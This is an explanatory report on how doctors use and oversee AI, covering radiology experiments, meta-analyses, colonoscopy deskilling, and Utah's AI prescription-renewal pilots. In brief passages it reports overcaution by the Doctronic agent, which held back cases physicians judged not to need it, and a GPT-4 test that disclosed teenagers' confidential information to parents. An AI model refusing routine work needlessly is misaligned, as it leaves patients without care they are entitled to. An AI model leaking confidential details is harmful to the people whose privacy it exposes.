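The strength of the AI's evidence is how much more likely its output would be if the patient had the disease than if they did not. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's evidence and their own reading (b = d = 1), and assesses the strength of the AI's evidence given what they already know. The radiologists' behaviour best matched a model that departs from this ideal in two ways. They gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (b < d), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation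 neglect. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Two hypothetical patients show why these errors need different remedies. For the first, a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI has detected something the radiologist missed, and its output is nine times as likely in a patient without pneumonia as in one with it. The radiologist should therefore lower the odds to 4 to 9, a chance of 31%. A radiologist who gives the AI half weight (b = 0.5) divides the odds by only three, the square root of nine, and ends at 57%, which is closer to the correct estimate but still makes pneumonia more likely than not. Agarwal and colleagues show that if underweighting the AI were the only error, AI would always help somewhat.

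The second patient has a persistent cough, but their X-ray is slight evidence against pneumonia. The radiologist weighs both and estimates a 60% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 3 to 2. The AI has no information about the cough. Its output would normally halve the odds, but it is based on the same X-ray features that the radiologist has already taken into account, so the estimate should stay at 60%. If the radiologist treats the output as independent evidence, they count the X-ray twice. The odds fall to 3 to 4, or 43%, and they now think pneumonia is less likely than not. The AI has made their decision worse even though its reading of the image was reasonable.

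Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help the first patient but harm the second. If the second radiologist had given the AI half weight, they would have ended at about 51%, so giving it too little weight would have partly offset the double counting.

These radiologists had read about how the AI was developed and how it compared with radiologists, had seen its output for 50 example patients, and had been told that it used only the X-ray. They had to pass a comprehension test before starting, and only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. They still lacked the skill to use this information to judge how much weight to give the AI's output in each case. This is a gap in AI literacy, but ordinary lessons about what AI can and cannot do seem unlikely to close it.

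Software could instead ask for the radiologist's estimate and combine it with the AI's. But radiologists who knew this might exaggerate their estimates to get the result they wanted, a problem that Agarwal and colleagues leave for future work. They also measured accuracy against the combined view of five chest specialists, so if those specialists shared a mistake, an AI that avoided it would be scored as less accurate.

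Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also gave weight to their own first assessments when the AI was often more accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that informative advice can make decisions worse when people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know. But not all doctors under-rely on AI. The radiologists Spitzer and colleagues tested agreed with about nine in ten of GPT-4's correct diagnoses.

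### The argument that human review makes AI worse

In their August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that it might be better to leave doctors out if they cannot combine AI advice with their own judgement. They think AI already rivals or beats doctors at five mental tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests, and that a doctor who checks its work is likely to make the results worse.

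A doctor's review can improve a weaker AI's results but worsen a more accurate AI's results, even if the doctor reviews both equally well. Suppose a doctor corrects 60% of an AI's wrong answers and mistakenly overrules 4% of its right ones. If the AI gets 700 of 1,000 cases right, the doctor corrects 180 errors and overrules 28 right answers, raising the total to 852. If the AI gets 950 right, the doctor corrects 30 errors and overrules 38 right answers, lowering the total to 942. The more accurate AI leaves too few errors to correct to make up for the right answers lost.

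Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites research in which people overrule algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, a tendency that is strongest among experts. The essay also reports that OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internal medicine physicians who reviewed 302 of them. In a 2023 randomised trial it describes, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Some of that gain may have come from the AI adjusting the dose more often than a doctor with a full clinic could.

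Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. That is a reason to check their sources, especially the pooled studies they cite as evidence that human review does harm.

### What the pooled studies found

One of these, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. On this scale, 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

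The results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, people alone spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In a version with bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, knowledge of the task, such as how to read X-rays, matters more than AI literacy.

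In more than 95% of the systems studied, people made the decision themselves after seeing the AI's input. Medical Economics instead describes the loss as coming from a human who "double-check[s]" the AI's work. A doctor who overrules an AI only when something looks badly wrong might cause a smaller loss. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, mostly involved older kinds of AI, and covered many fields besides medicine.

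The article's other pooled source is a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The article quotes it as finding that teams of doctors and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. This review supports the article less than the 2024 analysis does, because failing to beat the AI is a weaker result than doing worse than it.

An October 2026 update (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers only generative AI. AI agents searched the literature and extracted results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it falls to 0.20 when eight unusual experiments are excluded. The loss therefore persists with newer AI, though the results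 varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic.

There is much less pooled evidence on doctors using LLMs. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found just ten peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Two of them could be combined to compare overall scores for diagnosis and management, and together they showed that doctors with LLMs scored 4.9 points higher than doctors alone. A new study's result might fall anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. Where studies also tested the AI alone, doctors with AI did not always beat it. In the second Lahore trial, discussed under training, the model alone beat the physicians who used it.

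### Objections to removing the doctor

Goh and colleagues warn against using their results to justify diagnosis without physicians, partly because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in the vignettes. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) also notes that most studies comparing AI with doctors rely on such vignettes, and that these studies do not establish safety in real care. In the radiology experiment, the clinical history, which the AI did not have, made doctors more accurate.

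AI is getting better at gathering facts, though. According to Medical Economics, physician judges rated Google's AMIE system favourably for taking a medical history in 85% of 159 simulated consultations, compared with 50% for physicians. Simulated patients may be easier to interview than the members of the public in the Oxford trial, many of whom left out symptoms. Chatbots also cannot do physical examinations, such as pressing on a patient's abdomen.

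Better answers may also fail to make patients healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji raises this objection to the essay and points to the Kenyan clinics, where AI improved the quality of decisions but treatment failed about as often as without it. That trial did not test AI alone, so it cannot show whether removing the clinician would have been better or worse. Its result is still a good reason to want trials that follow patients before anyone removes the clinician.

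Average accuracy also doesn't measure how serious each error is. In the example of 1,000 cases, the doctor's review lowered the number of correct answers from 950 to 942, but patients could still be better off if the doctor caught the most dangerous errors. It is unclear whether doctors are better at catching the worst errors. In the patient-management trial, the potential for severe harm was nearly the same with and without the chatbot. To find out, researchers would need to compare doctors' answers with those of the AI alone, in a study large enough to include rare but disastrous errors.

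Someone must also be accountable for the result. The medical reference service epocrates notes in its summary of the essay that liability rules assume a supervising human and that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said physicians must stay in the loop and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. These are serious reasons to keep a doctor in charge, but they do not make the doctor's review more accurate.

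A hospital could also divide the work between AI and clinicians. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most of their cases would be best handled by either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few by a radiologist with AI. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments could explain the result. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol also favour separate roles, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. But when an AI working alone is confident and wrong, its error reaches the patient without a clinician checking it.

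### The Polish colonoscopy study

The *JAMA* essay predicts that AI will pull further ahead of doctors, partly because those who use it will lose their skills. Most of the direct evidence for this loss of skill comes from one Polish study, by Budzyń and colleagues, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software but still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after.

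*Augmentation or erosion* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies (28.4%) before the software was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. If the patients were otherwise similar, about 60 more people in every 1,000 had no adenoma found. The true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń and colleagues did not assign patients or periods at random, so the groups they compared may have differed. The review lists seasonal variation, trends over time and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations for the drop. For example, if doctors began to save the software for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the unassisted group would have fewer adenomas to find. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

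If the drop is real, it could reflect a change of habit more than a loss of ability. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on. Doctors used to waiting for the software's marks might keep searching less widely when it is off. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* states that it is uncertain whether changes in focus or gaze explain the lower detection.

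### Follow-up studies in 2026

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
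|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group after adjusting for differences between patients. The results are precise enough to make a fall as large as the main Polish estimate unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller one. The measure also leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor may miss first. Nearly a year and a half of extra practice could also have hidden some loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors.

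Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using the software. That is only partly reassuring, because few hospitals that buy such software will remove it. The Polish arrangement, in which doctors work with AI on some days and without it on others, is closer to what most hospitals will face.

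The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it. Some doctors found its sound alerts disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues think experienced ones may have been reluctant to use it effectively. If they were ignoring it, they had little chance to become dependent on it, and the trial would be a weak test of deskilling in doctors who rely on AI.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after the software was introduced. The study ran for three years, so ordinary improvement with experience could again have hidden a loss of skill.

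### Whether lost skill makes AI errors harder to notice

A doctor has to find a growth without help to notice that software has missed it. A doctor who loses that ability therefore does worse unaided and is also less able to check the AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) lists her paper among works showing that automation often erodes people's ability to catch what a machine misses.

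The loss of skill could be hard to see while the AI is working. Suppose software marks 90 of every 100 growths, and a doctor finds five of the ten it misses, for a total of 95. If the doctor's own skill falls by a fifth, roughly the relative drop in the Polish study, they find four of the ten and the total is 94. A hospital that tracked only the total would probably not notice. If the software failed, though, the doctor would miss many more growths than before their skill declined.

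None of these studies measured whether deskilled clinicians catch fewer AI errors. The Polish study and the last phase of the Norwegian trial measured work without AI. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists most, which is indirect evidence that skill helps. But losing a skill may differ from never having had it. A direct test would give the same clinicians AI advice with planted errors before they started using AI regularly and again a year later, and compare them with a group that had worked without it.

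AI literacy would do little to prevent deskilling. A doctor could understand how detection software fails and still lose the habit of searching the whole screen. Regular practice without the software seems more promising, but whether doctors get it depends on how their hospital organises its work.

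## Approving what an AI has written or prescribed

Some AI systems produce a finished reply or prescription and leave the clinician only to approve it. A clinician who cannot properly judge the work before approving it has only nominal control. To have real control, a person must:

- know that the AI acted
- see what it relied on
- have the time and skill to check its work
- have the authority to stop it before it takes effect

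AI literacy can help people check an AI's work, because someone who knows how a system tends to fail knows where to look. It can also alert a doctor to information the system never had. But it cannot give a doctor more time for each message or reverse a prescription the patient has already collected.

### Replies to patients

Some US doctors use LLMs to draft replies to patients' online portal messages. Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch mistakes in these drafts in a 2025 *npj Digital Medicine* simulation study. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area received 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. The errors were either false statements or omissions that could harm the patient.

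*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that 13 to 15 of 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with errors in AI-drafted patient messages, and that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them. If both ranges refer to individual drafts, as they appear to, then 7 to 9 doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, and at least four more edited it but left the error in. A hospital that took any edit as proof of careful reading would overestimate how much checking its doctors did.

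These doctors knew that an AI had written the drafts, and they could change every word, so a lack of authority cannot explain the result. They probably also had the medical knowledge they needed. They may have checked the drafts too little, as in automation bias, or may not have known that such drafts can leave out something important. Three-quarters of them considered the drafts safe. That looks like a gap in AI literacy, although some may have meant safe as long as a doctor read them first.

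All 20 doctors worked from AI drafts, so the simulation cannot show how many of the same errors they would have made without them. This limitation matters most for the omissions, since a hurried doctor writing from scratch might also forget a warning.

The time that AI drafts save leaves little room for checking them. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message, which implies that a reply normally took a little under five minutes. Opening the patient's record to confirm a single dose could easily use up those 20 seconds, and the NYU researchers warn that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may cancel out the gain. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a larger study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, has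 a similar warning in its title.

Patients who receive these replies may not know that an AI was involved and are unlikely to be able to tell from the text. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals read ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They correctly identified 73% of the AI's replies but only 50% of the doctors' replies.

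The same review describes a test by Tse and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered messages sent from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or other proxy had written the message, the model recognised this only 76% of the time. In fewer than 1% of cases, it disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. A doctor approving such a draft has to check who will read it as well as whether it is true, because an accurate sentence about contraception could reveal a teenager's secret to a parent.

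### Notes of consultations

Many doctors now also sign visit notes written by an "ambient scribe", an AI tool that listens to the consultation. According to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, these scribes are among the fastest-spreading AI tools in medicine, and many physicians find that they reduce paperwork and burnout. Insurers and regulators worry that they may also inflate bills by recording more diagnoses and more complex visits. These are concerns, not measured error rates, and Biro and colleagues' results are a poor guide to how many errors doctors miss in notes.

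A doctor who signs an AI-written note was at the appointment and can check the note against their own memory. This should help them notice an invented symptom, but it is less useful for spotting something the software left out, especially if they read the note at the end of a long clinic. Another doctor who relies on the note months later has no memory of the appointment and may not know that an AI wrote the note, so they are much less likely to notice a mistake.

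### How Utah's renewal pilot works

Drafts and notes have no effect until someone sends or signs them, but an AI agent can take that step itself. In Utah, an agent built by the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules for 12 months so that the company could test the agent, and the pilot became public in January 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title, lets the agent renew about 190 medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. The medicines include blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The agent cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew controlled drugs such as opioids.

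To renew a prescription through the AI system in Utah, a patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, what else the patient takes, and whether they have had side effects, new health problems or the blood tests they were due. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal; otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The patient pays $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

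The agreement reduces physician review in three phases. In phase one, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the agent sends the renewal and a physician reviews it afterwards. In phase three, physicians review only 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Accounts differ on when phase one can end. Under the agreement, it covers the first 250 patients, but Becker's Hospital Review reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement lists at least nine groups of medicines, so checking 250 prescriptions in each would require more than 2,000 checks in advance. If phase one covers only 250 patients in total, the agent could start renewing a blood thinner on its own after physicians had checked mostly statin prescriptions.

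### Which stage of review was in force

The pilot was still in phase one on 21 April, when the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that a physician approved every prescription renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Early news reports had said the AI renewed prescriptions without a physician. The department also wrote that reaching 250 patients is not enough to begin phase two, because Doctronic must first show consistent safety. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) still described a doctor's approval as compulsory for every renewal.

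A physician in phase one has the authority to stop the AI and knows that it acted, but it is less clear how much information they can see. If they see only the patient's answers and the pharmacy record, they may have no way to discover a worrying blood test. The state's documents also don't give a minimum time for each review.

The physicians also have less reason than usual to be careful. Under the agreement, the state will not enforce certain rules on professional conduct against a clinician who relies on the AI while acting solely as the "named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. The exemption may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the role, but it lets clinicians put their names to decisions without the usual professional responsibility for them.

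In phase two, a physician who finds a mistake can warn the patient, but perhaps not before the patient has taken the first dose. In phase three, physicians have no control over most renewals. If two dangerous renewals went out in a month and physicians reviewed a random tenth of all renewals, they would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing at least one of them. Over time, samples like this can show how often the agent makes mistakes, but they cannot protect most of the patients affected.

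### How often physicians agreed with the AI

According to Origo, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other cases the AI asked for more information or a closer check. Physicians thought this caution was justified 69% of the time and excessive 31% of the time. For every 1,000 cases, that works out as:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
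|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI held the case back | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The 87 cases of excessive caution took extra time, but the 65 renewals that a physician disagreed with are more worrying. Although the physician could stop such renewals in phase one, in phase two they would go to a pharmacy before any physician had looked at them.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the disagreements so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic itself supplied the analyses of these disagreements.

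The 91% may also be too high. The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic's service and were checking a decision the AI had already made, which could have influenced their own. In a fairer test, independent physicians would decide each case before seeing the AI's answer.

Newer records show more safety concerns. On 22 October, KUER, a public radio station in Utah, published data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) recounts that patients made 2,317 refill requests between January and September, of which the AI completed nearly 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, two physicians both disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. That is at least about 2% of the reviewed renewals, since physicians may not have reviewed all of those the AI completed.

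These records are hard to reconcile with the earlier rates. If the AI recommended renewal in 72% of all requests, it should have completed far more than a quarter of them. The 72% probably excludes people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a medicine that was not on the list, but the published figures do not show whether it does. "Completed by the AI" also cannot mean that no physician was involved if phase one was still in force.

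### The company's safety claims

Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic. The agreement figure is well above the roughly 85% overall agreement in the table, and may cover different cases. The lack of adverse events is weak evidence about the AI by itself, because physicians were there to stop its mistakes. Even 600 renewals without serious harm would be compatible with a true rate as high as one in 200. The state has asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's figures.

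Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. Becker's Hospital Review reports that co-founder Adam Oskowitz called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company's own scientists wrote the study and nobody had reviewed it independently, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The study also tested urgent care decisions about new problems, whereas a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment still suits the patient. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so many of the matching plans followed different diagnoses. This can be harmless, since two viral infections may both need only rest and fluids, but it suggests that matching the clinician's plan was not a very demanding test.

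### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service was running. In a letter of 20 April, it called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if needed, and look for side effects and new drug interactions. Without this, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. At an earlier meeting, the board's chair, Alan Smith, had said he was afraid nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

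The state refused to suspend the pilot, mainly because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. That is a much stronger response to the objection to phase one than to the objection to later phases. Patients' own doctors have no say in any phase. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told the board that individual physicians could not opt out because the choice belonged to the patient.

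The strongest evidence for the board's position is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which was written in May and defends the pilot. The *Policy Memorandum* accepts that a pharmacy record leaves out blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. A patient's kidneys might have started to fail since the last prescription, or a specialist might have told them to stop the medicine. The agent is supposed to pass complicated cases to a physician, but it can do so only if something in the record or the patient's answers reveals the problem. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article quoted by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

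The office replies that many human renewals are based on no more information than the AI has. Clinicians covering for a colleague often approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills using only the pharmacy's records. If so, doctors often have only nominal control over renewals too, and the board was comparing the AI with a standard that doctors themselves often don't meet. But the office also concedes in the memorandum that missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the pilot's whole purpose.

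The office decided against requiring access to patients' full records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share them or book a free video appointment, and ask those who refused both why. It argued that the medicine list already excluded drugs that need routine blood tests. But the missing information evidently mattered for some medicines on the list, because in the same memorandum the office proposed that patients have recent laboratory results on file before renewing certain blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure medicine.

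The office also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that several medicines have since come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

### What patients were told and what they understood

Before the agent discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient that they are dealing with generative AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge this before continuing. Doctronic must also explain the pilot, obtain consent and say that the patient can ask for a human physician at any point.

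Patients learn from these disclosures that the AI acted and how to ask for a human. The disclosures don't have to explain that the agent may be unable to see recent test results, or whether a physician will review the renewal before or after it goes to the pharmacy. Patients need to know both to use the service well. Someone who assumes that the AI has their hospital record may not think to mention last week's kidney test. The agent's questions could still prompt them to mention it, but only if they know the result and realise that it matters.

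Nobody appears to have measured what patients understood. The measures planned in the agreement include how often the AI agrees with physicians, requests for human review, the time each renewal takes and patient satisfaction. None of these shows whether a patient knew what information the AI could access. Few requests for human review could mean that patients were well informed and content, or that they thought a physician was already checking everything.

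In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service denied that a doctor-patient relationship existed, stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office considered these terms inconsistent with the pilot and proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. Before any such change, a patient who read the terms carefully could have misunderstood the company's responsibilities, and more AI literacy would not have corrected the misunderstanding.

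### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a second pilot in which an AI starts treatment. The pilot is open to adults with mild or moderate acne, who photograph their faces with an app from the New York company Nolla Health and enter their medical history. The AI scores the acne, chooses one of eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

Physicians check the AI's acne prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). For the next 400 patients, they review the prescriptions weekly after the AI has sent them, and after that they check at least 10% once a month. Physicians therefore stop approving prescriptions in advance earlier than in the Doctronic pilot, although they later review a slightly larger sample.

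The lower risk probably justifies some of this difference. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, points out that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, whereas a wrongly renewed blood thinner could cause a fatal bleed. But a clinician has already diagnosed Doctronic's patients and chosen their medicine, while Nolla's AI does both itself. If it mistakes another skin condition for acne, there may be no earlier examination to reveal the error.

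Each Nolla prescription carries a clinician's name even though no person writes it. Once advance review ends, a pharmacy may fill a prescription that the named clinician has never seen. A pharmacist who trusted the name would then be relying on a check that had not happened. Doctronic's agreement handles this better because it requires renewals to be clearly labeled for pharmacists as produced by an AI.

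However, Nolla's reviewers may be more independent. The company met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The state made further changes for August AI, which plans to renew about 148 medicines. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's pilot includes better links to medical records, clearer liability terms and outside evaluation. These changes address several of the objections to Doctronic's pilot without requiring patients to know more about AI.

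### The case for the pilots

Missed renewals can also harm patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites estimates that link failure to take medicines as prescribed with about 125,000 US deaths and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending each year. These figures greatly overstate what faster renewals could achieve, since they include people who stop because of side effects or forget. But some people run out because they cannot get an appointment, and for them an imperfect check may be safer than a gap in treatment.

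Access to doctors in Utah is poor and may get worse. By one estimate in the memorandum, 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). AI is also cheaper than seeing a doctor. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its physicians. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and some of its medicines cost about $50 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

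There is little evidence yet that patients have benefited from the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its status report that it had no robust data on benefits, only anecdotes about support in several languages, round-the-clock access and more thorough questions about medical history. To find out whether the service prevents gaps in treatment, researchers would need to compare how often similar patients ran out of medicine with and without it.

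Patients could get many of these benefits even if a physician approved every renewal, since they would still avoid the appointment. Clinicians would save less time, because someone would have to read each case. Reducing review therefore matters much more to the state's goal of easing the doctor shortage than to its goal of helping patients who have run out of pills.

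## Patients facing decisions they cannot see or contest

Patients in Utah's prescription pilots choose to use an AI and are told about it first. People whose health insurer uses prediction software usually make no such choice, and may learn of a decision only when they get a letter ending their care.

### How nH Predict allegedly ended nursing care

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private version of the US government's health insurance for older people. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of nursing care and physical therapy in July, then told him more days were not medically necessary. His physical therapists disagreed. His family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later, according to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024).

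His estate and seven other plaintiffs are suing UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth, which built software called nH Predict. The software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. It then estimates how long the patient will need care and sets a target discharge date.

Such a prediction can be accurate on average and still be a bad rule for individual patients. Suppose patients like Lokken need 20 days of care on average, but some need 35. An insurer that stopped paying on day 20 would cut those patients off 15 days too early.

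The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions in much this way, with managers telling staff to keep nursing stays within 1% of the predicted days and disciplining or firing those who did not. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, staff could have extended some stays only by shortening others.

UnitedHealth denies these allegations. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. UnitedHealth says its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer each doubtful case to a physician, one of about 122, who reviews the patient's records and decides. A spokesperson also told Becker's that physicians decide what is medically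 necessary, "not AI" (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

Both accounts could be partly true. A physician might sign every denial but review a case only because the patient is about to pass the predicted discharge date. If physicians then almost always end the coverage, they may have only nominal control. To find out, a court would need to know how often physicians extended coverage past the predicted date and how long they spent on each case.

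A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). This fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth's staff took over the reviews when the software was introduced, so stricter human reviewers could have caused some or all of the increase.

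### What the court has decided

US law normally requires Medicare patients to finish a four-level appeals process before they sue. None of the plaintiffs had finished it, but Judge John Tunheim let them sue because they alleged that the process was futile (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). They claimed that UnitedHealth sent a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got far enough to reach a court. At that stage a judge has to assume that such allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that they are.

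Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, including those under the insurance laws of Minnesota, Oregon and California. Federal Medicare law already regulates how these insurers decide on coverage, and it overrides state law on the same subject. The other two claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that goes with a contract, survived because UnitedHealthcare had told members in its documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions.

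The case therefore depends on whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, and the court may never need to decide whether nH Predict's estimates were accurate. An insurer that had made no promise about who decides might have avoided the lawsuit.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions. But the company can withhold the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind the software, because the court did not think they were relevant to the contract claims. The court did not decide whether nH Predict determines coverage.

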